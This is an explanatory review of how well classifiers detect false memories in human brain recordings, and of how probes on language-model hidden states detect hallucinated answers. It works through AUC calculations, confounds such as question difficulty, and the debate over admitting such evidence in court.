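AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since Φ(0.176) = 0.57, d′ is 0.176 × √2, or about 0.25.

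Suppose we flag every recall that scores below the midpoint between the two centres. Each centre is then 0.125 standard deviations from the cut-off. Since Φ(0.125) is 0.55, we would flag 55% of the intrusions and 45% of the correct recalls.

If 20 of 100 recalls are false, the classifier flags 11 of the 20 false ones and 36 of the 80 true ones. Of the 47 flagged recalls, 11 are false, so a flag raises the estimated chance that a recall is false from 20% to 23%. Of the 53 recalls without a flag, 9 are false, so the absence of a flag lowers that chance to 17%.

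Overall, 55 of the 100 decisions are correct. We would get 80 right by simply accepting everything the person said.

A stricter cut-off only slightly raises the share of flags that are correct. One that flags only 5% of the true recalls would flag 4 true recalls and, on average, 1.6 false ones. About 29% of the flags would be correct, but more than 18 of the 20 false recalls would be missed.

The same calculation with the midpoint cut-off shows how much better a classifier would have to be:

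| AUC | d′ | False recalls flagged (of 20) | True recalls flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.25 | 11 | 36 | 23% |
| 0.62 | 0.43 | 12 | 33 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 14 | 25 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 16 | 15 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 19 | 4 | 83% |

The highest average AUC in either study, for any type of recall, was 0.62. Even with an AUC of 0.90, nearly half of the recalls flagged as false would be true, because true recalls are four times as common as false ones.

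Herz and colleagues suggest stimulating the brain during states that predict a false recall, to test whether those states cause the error. With an AUC of 0.57 and the midpoint cut-off, researchers would stimulate before about three correct recalls for every intrusion. They could still compare error rates with and without stimulation, but would need many recalls to see an effect.

### Whether tasks that produce more errors would help

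Herz and colleagues reply that free recall is a poor task for training such classifiers because it produces few errors. They expect better predictions from procedures designed to produce false memories, such as the Deese-Roediger-McDermott word lists. In recognition tests with these lists, true and false recognition can be about equally common, which would give a classifier many more errors to learn from.

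The gain in free recall might be smaller. Herz's patients each studied about 47 lists of unrelated words. If every list had a missing theme word and patients falsely recalled 40% of these words, as Roediger and McDermott's students did, each patient would produce about 19 more intrusions, not quite doubling the average of 24 usable ones.

More errors would also not help much if they were harder to detect. A missing theme word comes from outside the list but fits its meaning. The closest equivalent in Herz's categorised lists is an outside intrusion from a current category, the one type the classifiers could not reliably detect. This suggests that false memories of theme words may be harder to predict than other intrusions, although the result comes from only 17 patients and does not rule out a weak signal.

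Li's participants each contributed around 5,000 recalls, but the average AUC was still below 0.6. The main limit for scalp EEG may therefore be the signal itself rather than the amount of data. More data may still help with implanted electrodes, which record more clearly.

*Shared memories of event details in the human brain* (2026) used misleading information to create false recalls, then measured how similar brain activity was between people who shared the same true or false memory. This does not directly test whether one person's brain activity can predict a single false recall.

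For the September 2026 preprint *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues recorded 3,506 single neurons in 97 patients. The patients took a recognition test in which some new images resembled ones they had seen, and they often mistook these for old ones. Some neurons responded differently to correctly recognised old images and falsely recognised new ones, while others followed the patient's answer. Groups of these neurons in the hippocampus predicted whether the patient had actually seen the image before. Groups in the pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region involved in preparing actions, predicted the patient's answer.

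Implanted electrodes like those Herz and colleagues used combine the activity of many neurons. If neurons that respond to the truth are mixed with neurons that respond to the person's decision, the combined signal could hide much of the difference between them. Recording single neurons might therefore improve prediction more than collecting additional errors would. However, Kurilenko's patients judged images on a screen, and neurons that distinguish old images from similar new ones may not distinguish a correct recall from an intrusion before the person speaks.

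## Reading past experience or present belief from brain scans

The electrical recordings of free recall gave average AUCs of 0.62 at most. *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) reported an AUC of 0.83 for single faces that people viewed in an fMRI scanner. That figure comes from an easier comparison than separating true memories from false ones, for which the same paper reported a much lower AUC. Courts would have good reason to be interested in a scan that could separate true from false memories with an AUC of 0.83.

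### Four hundred faces in the scanner

Sixteen participants tried to memorise photographs of 210 faces, seeing each for four seconds. About an hour later they lay in a scanner and saw 400 faces, half of them studied and half new. For each face they chose one of five answers: that they recollected details of seeing it, or that it was old or new, with high or low confidence. They called 70% of the studied faces "old" and 71% of the new faces "new".

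Rissman and colleagues reduced each trial to a single pattern of activity across about 23,000 voxels by averaging the scans from four to eight seconds after the face appeared, when the blood-flow response peaks. They left out brain areas that control movement so that the classifier could not succeed by detecting which button the participant pressed.

The classifier was a logistic regression, the same equation as a linear probe. It was regularised, which usually means that training penalises large weights. This helps keep it from fitting noise when it has 23,000 weights and at most 400 trials. For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of both kinds of trial and divided them into ten parts. They trained the classifier on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

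### Holding belief or history constant

Each trial has a history (whether the participant had studied the face) and a belief (whether the participant called it "old"). The AUC of 0.83 is for separating studied faces that participants called "old" from new faces that they called "new". These trials differ in both history and belief, so the classifier could use either. Rissman and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons in which only one of the two differed:

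| Trials to separate | What differs | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, called "old" / new, called "new" | Both | 0.83 |
| Studied, called "old" / studied, called "new" | Belief | 0.75 |
| New, called "old" / new, called "new" | Belief | 0.70 |
| Studied / new, all called "old" with low confidence | History | 0.59 |
| Studied / new, all called "new" with low confidence | History | 0.51 |

The classifier could tell fairly well whether a person felt that a face was old, even when every face in the comparison was new. It was much worse at telling whether a face really was old when the person had given the same answer for old and new faces. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 means that the best cut-off would sort about 56% of faces correctly.

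The table slightly exaggerates this gap because the history comparisons include only low-confidence answers. When the researchers limited the belief comparisons to low-confidence answers too, the AUCs fell to 0.67 and 0.66, which are fairer to compare with 0.59 and 0.51.

Murphy and Rissman's review for lawyers gives the figure of 0.83 as 83% accuracy, but the classifier sorted 76% of these trials correctly. Its accuracy reached 95% only for the trials with the most extreme scores.

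### How reading belief can look like reading history

A person with a false memory believes it, so a detector that detects belief will classify the memory as true. To identify false memories, a detector has to distinguish studied items from new ones among the items the person calls "old". This is the fourth comparison in the table.

To see how a classifier could do well without this ability, imagine one that reads belief perfectly and has no information about history. With the participants' average rates, 200 studied and 200 new faces would produce these answers:

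| | Called "old" | Called "new" |
|---|---|---|
| **Studied** | 140 | 60 |
| **New** | 58 | 142 |

The imaginary classifier labels every face in the left column as studied and every face in the right column as new. It is correct for 140 + 142 = 282 of the 400 faces, or 70.5%, and its AUC for history is also 0.705. If we test it only on faces that the participants judged correctly, its AUC is 1.0, even though it labels all 58 false recognitions as true memories.

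People's beliefs about their past are usually right, so any measure that tracks those beliefs will also track what they experienced to some extent. The imaginary classifier succeeds only because the participants remember correctly, and it fails wherever they misremember.

Rissman and colleagues' classifier seems to have relied on belief in much the same way. Higher activity in parts of the left frontal lobe and in the parietal lobes made it more likely to predict "old", both when it separated studied faces by whether participants believed they had seen them and when it separated new faces this way. Other experiments have found activity in these regions during both true and false memories.

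The classifier also worked without much spatial detail. When the researchers replaced the 23,000 voxels with the average activity of 80 large brain regions, the AUC for the first comparison fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. A broad change in brain state was therefore enough for most of the classifier's performance, without any record of a particular face.

### What could explain the remaining signal

The AUC of 0.59 was low but reliably above chance across the 13 participants with enough trials. The above-chance result could come from a trace of having seen the face, or from remaining differences in how strongly people believed they had seen it. Even when a person calls two faces "old" with low confidence, one may feel more familiar than the other, and studied faces tend to feel a little more familiar than new ones.

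Rissman and colleagues are cautious because the classifier performed at chance on faces that participants called "new" with low confidence. They suggest that it may have relied on small differences in how the faces felt to participants, rather than on whether they had seen the faces before.

But leftover familiarity should help with the "new" answers too. In a standard model, familiarity follows one bell curve for studied faces and another for new ones, and people divide the familiarity scale into five ranges, one for each answer. With this experiment's error rates, a perfect measure of familiarity would give an AUC slightly under 0.6 for both kinds of low-confidence answer. The classifier did not measure familiarity perfectly, so familiarity probably explains only part of the 0.59, and it does not explain why the "new" answers gave 0.51.

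Both results would fit a sensory trace that returns only when people feel they recognise a face. One of the two individual areas that best separated true from false recognition was in the right fusiform and neighbouring temporal cortex, which helps to process faces. But its AUC was only 0.57, and selecting the best result from thousands of overlapping areas tends to overestimate accuracy.

The experiment also could not test confident false memories, which matter in court because a mistaken witness may be certain. On average, participants said they recollected only 2.3 of the new faces and were highly confident they had seen another 11.2, too few to train a classifier. The new faces were also not chosen to resemble particular studied faces, and close resemblance can make true and false recognition harder to tell apart.

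### When nobody asks about memory

A second experiment tested whether a scan could distinguish studied faces from new ones even when people were not asked to remember them. Seven new participants rated how attractive each face was, without knowing that a memory test would follow. During the first half of the scan, they judged whether each face was male or female. The AUC for separating studied from new faces during this task was 0.56, not reliably above chance.

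In the second half, the participants took the same memory test as the first group, and the classifier's AUC for telling studied faces from new ones rose to 0.71. The classifier had therefore failed earlier because the task in the scanner did not involve remembering. Incidental study of the faces does not explain the failure, since these participants remembered the faces better than the first group had.

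Even the AUC of 0.71 could reflect belief rather than past experience. This comparison included every face, whatever the participant answered, so belief and past experience were again correlated. Participants remembered the faces well enough that a classifier that detected their beliefs perfectly would have reached an AUC of about 0.80.

During the male/female task, some visual and medial temporal areas responded less on average to studied faces than to new ones. This is the usual sign of priming, and it resembles the implicit visual signal in the shape experiment. The difference was too weak and variable for the classifier to use on single trials. Seven participants are too few to rule out a true AUC of 0.56, but a signal that weak would have little practical use.

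### Training on other people's brains

A forensic test would be more practical if researchers could train it on volunteers and then apply it to a witness. Rissman and colleagues tried this by training on all participants but one and testing on the one left out. The belief comparisons gave about the same AUCs as before, so the brain activity that accompanies a feeling of recognition is similar across people.

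The AUC for telling true from false recognition was no longer reliably above chance when classifiers were trained on other people. But it also did not differ significantly from the 0.59 for classifiers trained on the same person, so it is unclear whether the signal is specific to individuals. There is evidence of transfer between people only for decoding belief.

The signal for belief also transfers between kinds of memory. In a later experiment that Murphy and Rissman describe, participants wore a camera around their necks for three weeks. A week later, they viewed short sequences of photographs in the scanner and judged whether each sequence came from their own life or someone else's. A classifier trained on the face experiment correctly predicted these judgements more than two thirds of the time.

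A classifier trained on the photographs themselves identified whose life they showed with 91% accuracy. Participants were right on about 80% of trials, and some of the rest were "unsure" answers rather than errors, so there were too few false memories to test whether the classifier could separate them from true ones. The 91% accuracy could come mostly from detecting what participants believed, as with the faces people judged correctly.

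A brain scan for belief would be most useful when a witness is hiding what they remember, because investigators can simply ask an honest one. But Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, found that concealment made memories harder to detect. Their classifier separated recognised faces from new ones with an AUC of 0.67 when participants answered truthfully, but only 0.51 when they tried to conceal their memories, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

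### A murder conviction in India

Courts have used brain-based evidence of memory despite these problems. In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, relying in part on the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS) test. According to Murphy and Rissman, Sharma sat alone in an electrode cap and listened silently to statements based on the investigators' understanding of the crime, such as "I got arsenic from the shop". A computer analysed her brain activity and supposedly detected "experiential knowledge" of the events.

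The inventors of BEOS claim that it can tell memories of doing something from memories of witnessing it. That is a stronger claim about a person's past than Rissman and colleagues could support for photographs of faces, and in 2010 they knew of no peer-reviewed experiment describing BEOS. A month before the conviction, a six-member committee led by India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro-Sciences had called BEOS unscientific and recommended against using it in court or in investigations. India's chief forensic scientist objected that the committee had not visited the laboratories that used BEOS.

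Murphy and Rissman describe a 2015 fMRI experiment that used a mock theft to test whether a classifier could distinguish taking part in a crime from only knowing about it. One group planned and carried out the theft, another only planned it, and a third only learned some of the details. The classifier could detect whether a person knew details of the crime, but it identified the person's group no better than chance. An innocent suspect who had learned details from the police could therefore produce the same result as a thief.

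In May 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that courts could not admit the results of such tests, or evidence that investigators found by testing people without their voluntary consent. Murphy and Rissman cite later reports that investigators and lower courts kept using brain-based tests, possibly with coerced consent. Some supporters argue that even a doubtful test is better than the torture that Indian police might otherwise use, but this gives no reason to believe the results.

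### Technological and biological limits

Murphy and Rissman distinguish technological limits on detecting memories, which better scanners or algorithms could remove, from biological limits, which come from how memory works and would remain even with better equipment. For example, if a person never noticed the paisley pattern on a couch, they formed no memory of it for a scanner to find. People also reconstruct memories when they recall them, and recalling a memory can change it, so a scan taken a year after an event can at best show the memory as it is at the time of the scan.

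They think the similarity between true and false memories may also be a biological limit. If a false memory that someone believes produces the same brain state as a true one, a classifier can't use that brain state to tell them apart.

The face experiment is only modest evidence for this. Its main analyses blurred the brain scans over about 8 mm, which improved the classifier's accuracy overall but could hide fine patterns. A failure with these data does not rule out a difference that other instruments could detect. In the 2026 preprint by Kurilenko and colleagues, groups of single neurons in the hippocampus predicted whether a patient had seen an image. The limit for recently studied images may therefore be at least partly technological. Murphy and Rissman allow that better technology could reveal clear differences.

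Bernstein and Loftus pointed out in 2009 that cognitive scientists measure groups of memories, whereas police and lawyers want to know whether to believe an individual. Classifiers have partly answered this objection. Rissman and colleagues' classifier produces a score for one person and one face, but the score mainly indicates whether the person believes they have seen the face, which police and lawyers could usually learn by asking.

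### Whether courts should admit the evidence

Murphy and Rissman conclude that US courts should currently exclude expert testimony that a brain scan proves someone has, or lacks, a particular memory. Under the *Daubert* standard, which applies in federal courts and many states, a judge must assess whether an expert's method is reliable, but nobody knows the error rates of these methods in real cases. Other states use the *Frye* standard, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept the method, and they do not yet accept these methods for forensic use.

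More laboratory studies would only partly solve the problem of error rates, because the chance that a memory flagged as false really is false also depends on the proportion of all memories tested that are false. Researchers choose this proportion in an experiment, but no one knows it for witnesses to a robbery, and it probably varies with the type of event and how long ago it happened.

Murphy and Rissman call courtroom admissibility "a misdirected pursuit" for this research. If the best methods only detect what people believe, they test sincerity, as a lie detector does, and US courts have generally left judgements of sincerity to the jury. Jurors would also have to decide how far to trust an algorithm that even an expert might be unable to explain. Finally, they argue that treating a witness as a brain to read, and not as a person telling their own story, could undermine the legitimacy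 of trials. This last objection would apply even to a perfect detector. A critic could reply that wrongful convictions also undermine legitimacy, and that a perfect detector would prevent some of them.

Their position allows some exceptions. A defendant who offers a scan as evidence of innocence might face a lower standard of reliability than the prosecution, because US defendants have a constitutional right to present a defence. The dignity issue is also different when the person chooses to take the test.

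*Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024) still describes forensic use as a theoretical possibility. In the same year, Pérez-Mata and Diges identified the hardest cases as those where the memory of a witness or victim is the only prosecution evidence. Such cases face the problem that, as an expert said several years earlier in Scientific American's *What experts wish you knew about false memories*, there is no way to tell whether a particular memory is true without independent evidence, however vivid the memory is.

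Police could also use memory detection outside court, where the rules of evidence are looser. Murphy and Rissman say "maybe" we should welcome this, but they warn about false confessions. Interrogators sometimes supply details of a crime until an innocent suspect comes to remember committing it. Nobody has tested whether a scan could distinguish such a memory from a true one. If it could not, the scan might seem to confirm a false confession.

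## Probes that read errors from a language model's hidden states

It is much easier to collect data from a language model than from a person in a scanner. Each participant in the face experiment judged 400 faces. A program can ask a model 10,000 questions, check the answers against a key and save every hidden state without measurement noise. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early probe, a small classifier that used hidden states to predict whether a statement was true.

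### From a question to a score

To build and test a probe, researchers label a model's answers right or wrong, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each answer, fit the probe's weights, and compute the AUC on new questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* with two versions each of Mistral and Llama 3, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They used ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, with 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing where the dataset was large enough. In most datasets, they counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. They excluded refusals.

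The probe was a logistic regression. Orgad and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions and picked the layer where the probe worked best on them. Picking the layer using the test questions would have inflated the AUC, because the highest score among 32 layers is partly due to chance. The best layers were mostly in the middle or later part of the model.

The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes readings taken before the model answers from readings taken afterwards. A reading at the last token of the question comes early enough to stop the model from answering. But the model hasn't written anything yet, so the reading can only help predict whether its answer will be right. A later reading can also reflect what the model wrote.

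### Reading at the answer itself

Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at the "exact answer tokens", those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens that spell "Hartford". Earlier probes often used the last token of the whole response, by which point the model may be describing the city.

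This made a large difference. The AUCs for the Mistral model with extra training to follow instructions were as follows:

| Where the signal comes from | Trivia | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best measure of output confidence | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

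The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, a widely used dataset. In the pronoun task, the model decides which of two people "he" or "she" refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The last row shows the best of 14 measures, such as the probability of the least likely token in the answer.

The probe's advantage over that token probability depends on the model. On trivia, the probe had no advantage for the base versions of Mistral and Llama 3, which lack the extra training. For Mistral, the token probability gave an AUC of 0.85 and the probe gave 0.84. For Llama 3, both gave 0.82.

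The way Orgad and colleagues located the answer may also have helped the probe. In open-ended tasks, they searched each response for the reference answer, and asked a language model to extract the answer only when the search failed. The search therefore mostly located right answers, and the language model mostly located wrong ones. If the two methods tend to pick slightly different tokens, a probe could learn to detect which method was used. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the AUC also rose in tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where simple rules could find the answer.

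### Transfer between kinds of task

*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes earlier work as compelling evidence that language models have an internal, linear representation of truthfulness. If a model used the same representation for everything, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic.

To test for a universal signal, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, which seems to support such a signal. But a simple measure of output confidence, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another.

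They scored transfer generously, reporting whichever was larger, the AUC or 1 minus the AUC. A probe that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUC of 0.3, therefore scored 0.7. They did this to find signals that reverse between datasets, but someone using the probe on a new kind of question would not know to reverse it.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truthfulness in several ways, each specific to a skill. The probes' failure to transfer fits this view, but they would also fail to transfer if each had learned a quirk of its own dataset that happens to correlate with correct answers.

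### Question difficulty as a shortcut

One such peculiarity is how hard the questions are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy questions** | 90 | 10 |
| **Hard questions** | 30 | 70 |

A probe that detects only whether a question is easy gives the same score to all 100 answers in a given row. Easy questions account for 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones, so the probe's AUC is 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.125)/2, or about 0.81. But it detects nothing about the answers themselves, so if the model answered the same easy question ten times and got it wrong once, the probe could not identify the wrong answer.

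On TriviaQA, probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered, had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.77 across the four models, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for probes that read it at the answer. Much of what the later probes detected was therefore already available from the question. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so its hidden state at the end of the question may also have contained signs of the answer it was about to give.

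Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, built probes specifically to estimate this risk. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, instead of whether a single answer was wrong. For Gemma-4-E2B, one of five small models they tested, this raised the AUC on one dataset from 0.73 to 0.78. Their best probes of this kind came, on average, within about 4% of the best method that runs after the answer is generated on that dataset, and within about 7% on questions that require combining several facts. A baseline that used only question length did much worse.

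An estimate of a question's difficulty helps in deciding when a model should look something up. To find out whether a probe detects anything about the answer itself, researchers have to compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Picking out an answer the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues asked a model each question 30 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and selected the answer with the highest probe score. For example, when they asked the Mistral model which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The correct answer, Blaenavon, had the highest score.

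They grouped the trivia questions by how often the right answer appeared. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with three ways of choosing an answer:

| Questions | Most probable token at each step | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
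| Mostly right | 88% | 99% | 89% |

In the second row, picking one of the 30 answers at random would have been right 15% of the time. The probe's 53% cannot come from the question's difficulty or topic, since the probe chooses among answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer internally and still generate a wrong one.

But selecting the questions in that row requires the answer key. Across all questions, choosing answers with the probe beat taking the most frequent answer by only four percentage points, partly because the probe replaced some right answers with wrong ones. When the model was mostly right, the most frequent answer was correct 99% of the time, while the answer the probe chose was correct only 89% of the time. For the base Mistral model, the probe did slightly worse overall than the most frequent answer (62%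 against 65%).

It is also unclear what the probe detected in "Blaenavon". The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, so it may have picked up features that right answers tend to share, rather than a signal in the model that this answer was true. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect how a model recalls knowledge rather than whether the result is true.

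Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise, from the model's usual answer, what pattern of answers a question produces when the model is asked it repeatedly. They recognised questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated sampling would not expose these errors either, because the answers agree.

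### Realistic false statements

Azaria and Mitchell gave models statements, rather than answers to questions, about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics, and trained a classifier on the hidden state at the last token. They made false statements mostly by replacing a detail in a true one with a random wrong detail. For example, a false statement might give hydrogen an atomic number of 34. Some of the statements were absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies. A classifier could detect these by how unlikely the sentence is, and a model would rarely write them.

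In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated the experiment with the original statements and the same two models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, and got nearly the same results. At its best layer, the Llama classifier sorted 83% of statements correctly, even though each test topic was missing from the training data.

They then made the false statements more plausible. They replaced the value in each true statement with each of the other values in the dataset and had the model compute how probable each sentence was. They kept only facts for which the true version ranked among the most probable, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. For each of these facts, they randomly chose one false version that was at least about as probable as the true one. The best Llama classifier still sorted 77% of these statements correctly,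 so the lower probability of false statements cannot explain most of the original result.

In the hardest test, the models wrote the statements themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Another language model labelled the answers. The classifiers were trained on answers from all but one of the quiz websites behind TriviaQA and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 65% across the websites, and the averages for different layers were between 56% and 59%. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 59% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63.

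Servedio and colleagues selected these questions because a model that is sometimes right must contain some information about the fact. The selection also keeps difficulty about the same for right and wrong answers, so a classifier that had learned only difficulty would be correct about half the time. This may be one reason accuracy fell so far.

Orgad and colleagues did better on similar questions, where one right and one wrong answer competed. Their probe chose the right answer 78% of the time. It read the answer itself rather than the last token, and they used newer models. Their task was also easier in one way, because the probe only had to give its highest score to one of many right answers, while Servedio's classifiers had to classify every answer separately. A fair comparison would test both tokens on the same models and questions.

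### Dates, wording and the kind of answer

Comparing answers to the same question removes shortcuts that depend on the question. Most datasets have only one answer per question, so researchers need other controls.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how probes can use dates as a shortcut for predicting errors. Some test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data end. The model gets most of the easy questions right and the later ones wrong, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's test set, ConfabQA, adds questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong. The probe is then trained and tested on older facts alone, so the date can't explain its success.

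Its second control is a classifier that receives only features of the question, such as the year, subject area, length and certain keywords, instead of hidden states. If this classifier has an AUC of 0.80 and the probe has 0.82, the hidden state adds very little. According to the paper, studies of probes usually omit this control. The control covers only features that the researchers thought to include, so a probe that beats it may still rely on a different shortcut.

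A probe can also identify false answers by their wording. For example, if a program wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones, the probe could learn to tell the two styles apart. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this with a detector that uses only a text embedding, a vector that represents the text without using the model's hidden states. If this detector also has a high AUC, the paper attributes detection on that dataset to surface differences in the text. This inference could be wrong, because a text embedding may contain some factual knowledge.

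A probe might also use the kind of answer as a cue. If a model gets most countries right and most years wrong, a probe could do well by detecting whether the answer is a number. Testing years and countries separately would reveal this, because the cue would be the same for every answer within each test.

These checks matter even when the signal is clear. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used matched pairs of examples with three models of about 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.952, matching or beating 12 more elaborate designs. Nearly all the signal lay along a single direction, meaning one weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. This explains why simple probes work so well, but a difference in wording could also lie along a single direction.

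### Questions that mix Hindi and English

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether probes transfer between languages. Many people in India write to chatbots in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Singh made Hinglish versions of 2,242 Hindi questions, each with a passage containing the answer, by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a dictionary. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the Hindi and Hinglish questions, as well as 1,190 English questions.

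Probes trained on Hindi or English separated right from wrong answers in Hinglish with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99. The probes trained on Hindi transferred better every time. Singh suggests this is because the artificial Hinglish keeps Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi words.

A simpler possible explanation is that the Hindi probes were trained on a version of every test question. Singh trained them on all the Hindi questions, and each Hinglish question is an altered copy of one of those. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise its training data, which would help whenever the model did equally well on both versions of a question. Testing the probes on Hinglish versions of questions left out of training would remove the problem.

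Some of the labels may also be wrong, because Singh compared each answer's words with those of a single reference answer. A correct answer in different words could therefore count as a hallucination. If a model sometimes replied in English to a Hindi question, for example, the probe might be detecting the language of the reply. The proportion of answers that counted as right fell from 86% in English to 24% in Hindi for Llama 3.1, and from 61% to under 1% for Mistral (17 of 2,242 answers), which is too few for a precise AUC.

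The best Hindi-trained probe that read Mistral's hidden states before the answer used layer 2, where a model has done little processing, and it still reached an AUC of 0.94 on Hinglish. This suggests that some probes relied on surface features. Singh's results are encouraging about transfer between languages, but the high AUCs are weak evidence that what transfers is a signal of truth.

### Finding invented names in long answers

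People often ask models for whole essays, which mix true and false details. A single score for an essay would not show which details to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and a program can look them up.

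To get labels, Obeso and colleagues prompted models for detailed answers about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and published research. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial language model, search the web for each entity in the answers and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text. Claude caught 81% of these errors but also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

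The probe applies the usual linear probe equation to each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which gives the token a score between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. For example, the model might split "born in 2002" into "born", "in", "20" and "02", and only "02" may be wrong. If these tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the whole phrase scores 0.8.

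Training follows the same idea:

loss = (1 − ω) × token error + ω × entity error

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. The token error counts every token in an invented entity as wrong, while the entity error depends only on the highest-scoring token. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from all the tokens at first and can later concentrate on the one that reveals the mistake.

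Obeso and colleagues also tested an adapted probe, which adds small trainable components called LoRA adapters to the model's own layers. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, whereas a linear probe leaves the model as it is. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the AUCs were:

| Test material | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
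|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. The probes detected errors in long answers much better than either measure. They also did well on medical questions, which were not in the training data.

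The mathematics result is surprising because the researchers trained the probes only on entities. They suggest the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. But a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If the model writes longer solutions to harder problems, length could account for part of the AUC. Comparing right and wrong solutions of similar length would test this.

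A probe could also match some of the labels by detecting obscure names. Claude may find too little information on the web about a real but obscure person, and the name then counts as invented. The AUC of 0.90 measures agreement with Claude's labels, so it could be higher or lower than an AUC measured against the facts.

### What the scores allow in practice

The adapted probe catches 72% of the invented entities in long factual answers when its cut-off is set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. If 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, the probe would flag about 145 of them and 80 of the 800 supported ones, so about 64% of its flags would be right. This is far better than flagging false recalls from scalp EEG, but the probe would still miss about 55 invented entities.

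Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score rose above a cut-off. Without the probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cut-offs raised the percentage of attempted questions it got right. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

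The probes also miss some kinds of error. For example, a sentence that wrongly links a real scientist to a real discovery contains no invented entity to detect. The labelling sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but the method is not designed to find them.

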